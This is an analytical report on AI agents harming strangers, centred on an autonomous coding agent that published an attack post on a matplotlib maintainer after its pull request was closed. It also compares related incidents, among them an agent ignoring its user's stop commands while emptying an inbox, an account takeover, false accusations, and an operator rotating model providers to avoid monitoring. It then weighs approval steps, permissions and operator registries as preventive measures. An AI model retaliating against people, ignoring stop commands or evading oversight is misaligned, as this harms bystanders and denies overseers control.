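Ash differs from MJ Rathbun in that nobody had refused it anything, and a person asked for the accusation and supplied its content. The case shows that an agent can be gullible and obedient, which is mostly relevant to the possibility that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack. If an impostor could get an agent to denounce a stranger with a few messages, an operator could probably do it at least as easily. In another test, though, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system announcement on Moltbook that contained hidden instructions for other agents, and the agent decoded the instructions and refused.

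An earlier case in the same study led to an accusation that none of the researchers had requested. One of them had asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash later described this on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that an agent from outside the lab had put Ash on a public "arrests" list for "credential theft". The accusation was unfair, since the secret was hers and she had asked for the deletion. But the target was another agent, and nobody knows whether a human prompted the post, a common problem with evidence from Moltbook.

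One finding from the study also gives some support to people who doubt that MJ Rathbun acted alone. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents took the initiative. Even an agent instructed to act autonomously tended to ask its owner what to do next. Faulty scheduling in OpenClaw may partly explain this, and the researchers installed a newer version on 10 February, the day MJ Rathbun opened its pull request. Even then, they never saw an agent organize its own long-running work unless a person had explicitly told it to. MJ Rathbun's operator says they did tell it to, and also told it to stop asking about comments. The finding therefore counts against the idea that the agent took up long-running open-source work by itself, but much less against the idea that it wrote a single post without being told to.

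### Messages nobody wanted

Agents can also bother strangers with messages that aren't hostile. In December 2025, the organizers of AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal, asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. The agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. The organizers had not chosen the recipients or approved the emails before the agents sent them.

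That is much less serious than the attack post, but it happened in a similar way. In both cases the operators gave the agent a harmless general instruction and a way to contact strangers, and by their own accounts found out afterward what it had sent. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* argues that anyone who lets an agent deal with people unsupervised risks "annoying or even outright harassing people". There is strong evidence that such agents annoy people, but the evidence that they harass people without being told to still comes largely from one case.

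In some incidents in 2026, agents also posed as humans, as Moody recounted in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

### How the cases compare

The table includes the cases that bear most directly on how agents treat people, along with two from the X collection for comparison.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Did a person ask for it? | Had someone thwarted the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's attack post | A maintainer it had no other connection with | The operator denies it | Yes, by closing its pull request |
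| TomWikiAssist's complaint and blog post | Wikipedia editors | Perhaps the blog post; unclear for the complaint | Yes, by blocking it |
| Ash's false accusation | A fictional man, and the people who received it | Yes, a researcher posing as the owner | No |
| The "arrests" list | Another agent | Unknown | Not as far as anyone knows |
| AI Village's emails | Programmers who received them | Only for kindness in general | No |
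| The emptied inbox | The agent's user | No, the user told it to stop | Only by commands that it ignored |
| The Discord account takeover | The operator and another agent | No | Yes, by revoking its access |

Besides MJ Rathbun's attack, the only case in the table that comes close to retaliation is TomWikiAssist's complaint and blog post. Whether it counts as retaliation is debatable, because complaining about somebody who tried to shut you down is fairly ordinary, and some of the complaint was true.

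TomWikiAssist is still relevant to explaining the first attack. If MJ Rathbun was imitating people's angry posts, we would expect other agents to write similar ones, and TomWikiAssist did. Like MJ Rathbun's post, its post resembled a protest against discrimination, complaining that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own articles. This modestly supports the imitation theory, and the support would be stronger if TomWikiAssist's instructions turned out to be less combative than MJ Rathbun's.

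### Possible, but how common?

Unless a person secretly ordered or wrote the attack post, the post shows that an agent can respond to a routine refusal by researching a stranger and publishing an attack on him. The Wikipedia case makes it a little less likely that the matplotlib incident was a one-off.

The cases are very weak evidence of how often any of this happens. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many times people had refused agents something, including the times when the agent accepted the answer or moved on. Nobody has that number. If two agents retaliated in 2026, the rate would be one in 5,000 if agents met 10,000 refusals that year, but one in five million if they met ten million. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the same point about their own collection, which includes only incidents and doesn't count the times an agent could have misbehaved but did not.

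The number of attacks is uncertain too. People noticed MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist largely because both disclosed that they were AI agents. If an agent attacked someone under a human name, the victim might assume the attacker was a person. Shambaugh's case also became known because he helps run a very widely used library and wrote about his experience at length, whereas the maintainer of a tiny project might have told no one. Reports could also overcount attacks, since a person who wants attention can pose as an agent, or order one to make a scene, and then describe the result as spontaneous.

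On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack post, J. Nathan Matias (2026), a researcher of online harassment, linked to Shambaugh's account and asked for examples of AI agents used to harass and intimidate people. He also asked whether anyone was collecting them. He expected both directed and unintentional harassment to become more common, since people have long used simpler bots to harass others. That seems likely for directed harassment, because agents make it easier and some people already want to do it. His forecast for unintentional harassment is harder to judge, because the best-known example is still the one he linked to.

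## What would have prevented the attack or made its source traceable?

If the agent wrote the attack post without orders, the operator could have prevented it by reading it before it went online. An approval step would not have helped if the operator ordered the post. In that case, only the model, GitHub or the prospect of being traced could have stopped it.

### Approval, permissions and alerts

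A rule requiring the operator to approve posts about named people would easily have caught this one. Shambaugh's full name was in the title, and the agent had just downloaded his GitHub profile, so even a simple name search would have flagged the draft. The operator could then have read it in about five minutes.

The rule would have needed to be outside SOUL.md, where the model could ignore it and the agent could edit it. Keeping the blog's login from the agent would have been safer. The agent could have saved its drafts in a folder, and the operator could have uploaded the ones they accepted.

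The approval request also has to show the operator enough to judge the post. OpenClaw can ask a person to approve a shell command, but the command that uploads a post looks much the same whether the post is about NumPy or about Shambaugh. An operator who approved it without opening the file would still have published the attack. That is a danger with someone who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me", because people who dislike being asked tend to start approving everything. Asking only about posts that name someone would reduce the number of requests, though harmless posts would still trigger some, since a coding agent's blog will often mention maintainers.

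Narrower permissions would have limited the damage but might not have prevented the attack. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes GitHub's system for running coding agents. By default, an agent can only read a project, and separate jobs with their own limited permissions make any changes. Project owners can still give an agent direct write access, so the protection depends on how they configure the system.

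A similar arrangement could have let MJ Rathbun submit code but not publish web pages. The agent would still have needed to comment on pull requests to answer reviewers, so it could have posted its 1,100-word attack as a comment. Even so, Shambaugh would have been better off, because matplotlib's maintainers can hide or delete comments on their own project but had no control over the agent's blog.

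MJ Rathbun could have fixed bugs just as well without a public blog and kept its progress reports in a private file. The usual objection to restricting an agent is that it becomes useless. The Shamblog quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido Security, who thinks that anyone who removes OpenClaw's claws has "rebuilt ChatGPT with extra steps". That is a fair objection to taking away the shell, but it doesn't apply to the blog.

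Alerts come after publication, so they could only have reduced how long the harm lasted. The operator says the agent mentioned negative feedback, but a better alert would have included the post and Shambaugh's reply. This would have taken almost no effort, though the operator would still have had to act on the alert.

### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw's developers have tightened several defaults since February, mostly to protect operators from attackers. *Security Hardening in v2026.2.13* (Steinberger, 2026) announced more than 20 security changes on 14 February, three days after the attack post. One blocked the use of several high-risk tools through a web interface that lets other programs send commands to OpenClaw. At the end of March, OpenClaw began refusing to install add-ons if its scanner found dangerous code in them, unless the operator overrode the refusal. Neither change would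 have affected MJ Rathbun, which published its post with ordinary commands and a valid login.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 also made alerts less likely to reach the operator by stopping the agent's regular heartbeat checks from sending direct messages. The checks still ran, but they could send results only to group chats and channels. An agent that found an angry reply during a check could no longer tell its operator privately that way.

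The August release is more relevant because it added records of decisions about the agent's tool use and made it explicit who owns each request for approval. It also tied each review to the exact command reviewed, so that approval for one command cannot carry over to another. If MJ Rathbun's operator had used a version like this with approvals switched on, they might have been able to show whether they had approved the upload. But operators still choose how much freedom to give an agent, and this one gave it a great deal.

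In version 2.0, OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, was still off by default. It is sensible to criticize this on security grounds, but a sandbox would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun already ran on an isolated virtual machine. The default protection for strangers is still mainly the instructions in SOUL.md to be cautious.

### Could a model or its provider have stopped it?

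Nobody appears to have tested whether the models available in February would have refused to write this post in the same circumstances. Shambaugh expected ChatGPT and Claude to refuse an explicit request for such an attack. But if the agent acted alone, nobody made such a request, and most of its steps were ordinary for a coding agent.

The clearest warning was that the agent's draft post made up thoughts for a named person. A model could learn to stop before publishing such a draft, or the operator could have a second model check each post first. Such a check would sometimes block fair criticism, since an honest complaint about a company or an official also names people and guesses at their motives. Rather than refuse outright, the agent would do better to send the draft to its operator and carry on with its other work.

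According to The Decoder, the operator rotated between models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Much of the attack was probably still visible to the provider whose model wrote the post, because it would have received SOUL.md and probably the rejection and the research on Shambaugh. That would have been enough information for the model to refuse or for the provider's monitoring software to flag the draft.

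Rotating between providers does hide a pattern that builds up over days, such as MJ Rathbun's reactions to one refusal after another. A provider that handled only some of those requests might have seen nothing worth investigating. Providers could share lists of suspended customers to keep them from switching companies. But they would be exchanging information about private conversations, and one provider's mistake could shut a person out of all the providers sharing the list.

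None of this works on a model that runs on the operator's own computer. Shambaugh welcomed the AI companies' safety filters but wrote on The Shamblog that they "won't help us with open-source models running on people's personal computers".

### What a ban can achieve

Most popular projects with an AI policy allow people to use AI, but few of those policies allow for an agent like MJ Rathbun. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies, collected from a search of 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and 36 additional well-known projects and organizations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. A high level of human involvement, such as testing the change and being able to explain it, is required by 67.3%.

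Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 26 (13.8%) were bans on autonomous agents. That percentage is a share of the countermeasures, not of the 281 policies. If each ban came from a different policy, about 9% of the policies contain one. The study describes autonomous agents as "largely forbidden", but 26 bans aren't enough to show that. The description is more accurate in practice, because an unsupervised agent can't meet a requirement for human involvement.

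A ban on code from AI agents lets maintainers close a pull request without reviewing it and discourages honest operators from sending one. But agents can still submit code, so somebody has to refuse it, and a refusal prompted this attack. A clear written ban might have made it harder for the agent, MJ Rathbun, to present the decision as one man's prejudice, but it might also have led the agent to attack whoever wrote the ban.

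Some projects therefore give agents instructions to read before they submit anything. In a passage quoted by Hora and colleagues, the contributing guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. Another project, DSPy, tells agents to have their users submit the contribution themselves. Matplotlib could easily have added similar instructions. They might have worked, because MJ Rathbun promised in its apology to read projects' guidelines more carefully, which suggests that it had skimmed or skipped matplotlib's. But an agent has to open the file first, and one with "Don't stand down" in its instructions might have written a blog post about the notice instead of obeying it.

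Projects can also make refusals less personal. The maintainers of Vitest, a code-testing tool, label pull requests that seem to come from an agent "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a person responds. AutoGPT, which makes software for building agents, requires contributors to sign a legal agreement in a web browser, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the request. Under either rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to step forward or let the request close, and the agent would have had a weaker reason to single out Shambaugh.

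These rules also catch newcomers who are slow to reply. The signature works as a test because agents are still bad at logging in through a browser and careful owners don't give them broad access to an account. OpenClaw agents can already open websites and click on things, so the test may not work for long.

Manita and Amari compared six organizations' policies, partly by asking how each would have dealt with MJ Rathbun. They scored every policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects, and only matplotlib's got full marks for enforcement. That score relies on wording that the project may have added after the attack. Even strong enforcement doesn't protect against retaliation, because a project can ban an account but can't take down a post on somebody else's website. Manita and Amari found that none of the six policies covered retaliation.

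The agent also submitted a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, on 11 or 12 February. SymPy had adopted an AI policy a few weeks earlier, but it was written for cases where a person uses the AI. Contributors recognized the account and rejected the pull request anyway. Manita proposed a rule on autonomous agents the next day, but the project closed his proposal without adopting it, and the question was still open in May.

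The SymPy case shows that a project can turn away an agent without having a specific ban. MJ Rathbun is not known to have attacked anyone there, but this doesn't show that bans provoke agents. By then, the agent had already faced a public backlash and may have received its operator's instruction to be more professional.

### GitHub's rules and its response

On paper, GitHub's terms of service made a person responsible for MJ Rathbun from the start. Under the edition that took effect on 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account. A person may set up one free "machine account" for automated tasks, but must accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. Earlier editions had much the same rule.

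The rule makes somebody responsible without revealing who it is. GitHub requires a working email address, but a real name is optional on a free account. The address may not lead to a person. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent its own accounts, so a complaint sent to the registered address could have gone to an inbox that the agent was reading.

GitHub hosted both the blog and the account, and its terms allow it to remove content that breaks its rules, including its acceptable use policies on user safety and privacy. There is no public sign that GitHub removed the attack post, suspended the account or commented on the case. It may have struggled to decide whether an angry post about a code review broke any rule. Shambaugh had also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a record, but it could have left the pages online and blocked new activity. Doing so on 12 February would have stopped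 the agent about five days sooner.

On 12 February, the day Shambaugh published his first account, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described new settings for handling the wider flood of contributions. They let a project accept pull requests only from its existing collaborators, or from nobody. Either setting would have blocked MJ Rathbun's pull request, but also any from the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had written the issue. The same post describes Vouch, an experimental system in which trusted maintainers must vouch for contributors before they can take part. It would probably have excluded MJ Rathbun too, but it is hard on beginners who don't know anyone in the project.

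Later in the year, GitHub let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Requests from AI agents count toward the limit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* includes praise from OpenClaw, whose developers had built bots to fight spam in their own project. The limit would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun needed only one request to start the dispute. A limit across all projects could have slowed the agent in the following week, but GitHub was still only exploring that idea.

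The January 2026 blog post *GitHub has to change* proposed that the site distinguish human accounts from agents so that different rules could apply to each. The post was mostly about agents that work on a company's own code, but the idea would suit good first issues. Under such rules, GitHub could have turned MJ Rathbun away automatically, before any maintainer got involved.

A label would have to be fairly specific to be useful. Pull requests first drafted by an agent rose from 17% of the GitHub total in March to over 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Many of those presumably had a person in charge, so maintainers would learn more from a label meaning "nobody checked this before it was sent".

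### Linking agents to their operators

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for policy that goes further than labels by requiring that AIs be identifiable, their owners traceable and their operators liable, with platforms obliged to enforce it. He did not describe how this would work. Manita and Amari suggest some of the measures it could use: flagging bot accounts, signing code changes cryptographically, and letting users report an account for being an autonomous agent.

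A complete scheme might work like this:

1. The operator registers the agent with GitHub or a separate registry and proves who they are, perhaps with an identity document.
2. The operator's software creates two linked keys. The agent uses the private key, and the registry stores the public key with the operator's details.
3. The agent signs every code change, comment and post with the private key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can forge one with it.
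4. The website shows readers that an agent wrote the text and gives its registration number, but not the operator's name.
5. If the agent harms someone, that person complains to the registry. The registry forwards the complaint to an address the agent cannot read, and suspends the key if no human answers within a day.
6. The registry discloses the operator's name if a court orders it to.

Some technical standards for tracing agents already exist. Manita and Amari propose signing code with decentralized identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Each identifier leads to a document that lists public keys, which can prove that the same key signed two posts. It can't prove whose key it is, because anyone can create an identifier without asking an authority. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been working on a way for bots to sign their requests to websites, but it has the same limit.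 Somebody still has to check the operator's identity at registration, which is the expensive part.

Shambaugh used a simple version of the idea. He asked anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would let the operator prove control of the agent without giving a name, but it only works if the operator wants to come forward.

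Labeling would have added little, since MJ Rathbun already disclosed that it was an AI. Forwarding complaints to the operator would have helped more. If Shambaugh had complained on 11 February, either the operator would have had to answer by the next day or the agent would have lost its ability to post. To limit the damage to his reputation, the website would also have had to hide the attack post or attach a warning. If he had decided to sue, he could have asked one registry for the operator's name instead of tracing email and internet addresses. An operator who knew all this in advance might have read the post before it went up.

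### Anonymity and evasion

Ordinary users could lose their anonymity under the scheme, even though it is meant only for agents. A website can't require agents to register unless it can recognize them, and an agent with a human name and photograph looks like any other user. The website would have to make everyone prove that they are human, or accept that only honest operators will register their agents.

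Some contributors use pseudonyms to hide from a stalker, an employer or a government, and a leak from the registry could put them in danger. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. These would protect privacy better, but someone has to issue them fairly, including to people without official documents, and a dishonest user could give theirs to an agent.

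Complaints can also be abused. People like the strangers who tried to disable MJ Rathbun could send a registry hundreds of false complaints. A one-day deadline would then punish operators who were asleep or traveling, so the registry would need staff to judge complaints before it suspended anyone.

Operators who run their own models could avoid some of these controls but not all. There would be no model provider to refuse the request, keep logs or hold payment details. But the agent would still need an account to submit code to matplotlib, and GitHub could require a registered key whichever model the agent used. The attack post is harder to control because an operator could put it on a web host that requires no registration, where search engines and chatbots would still find it.

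Registration would work best on people who are careless but not malicious, since they might well sign up if projects required it. Shambaugh thought his attacker's operator was most likely one of them. Someone who wants to harass people would leave their agent unregistered or register it under a stolen identity, and the victim of the theft would have to answer the complaint.
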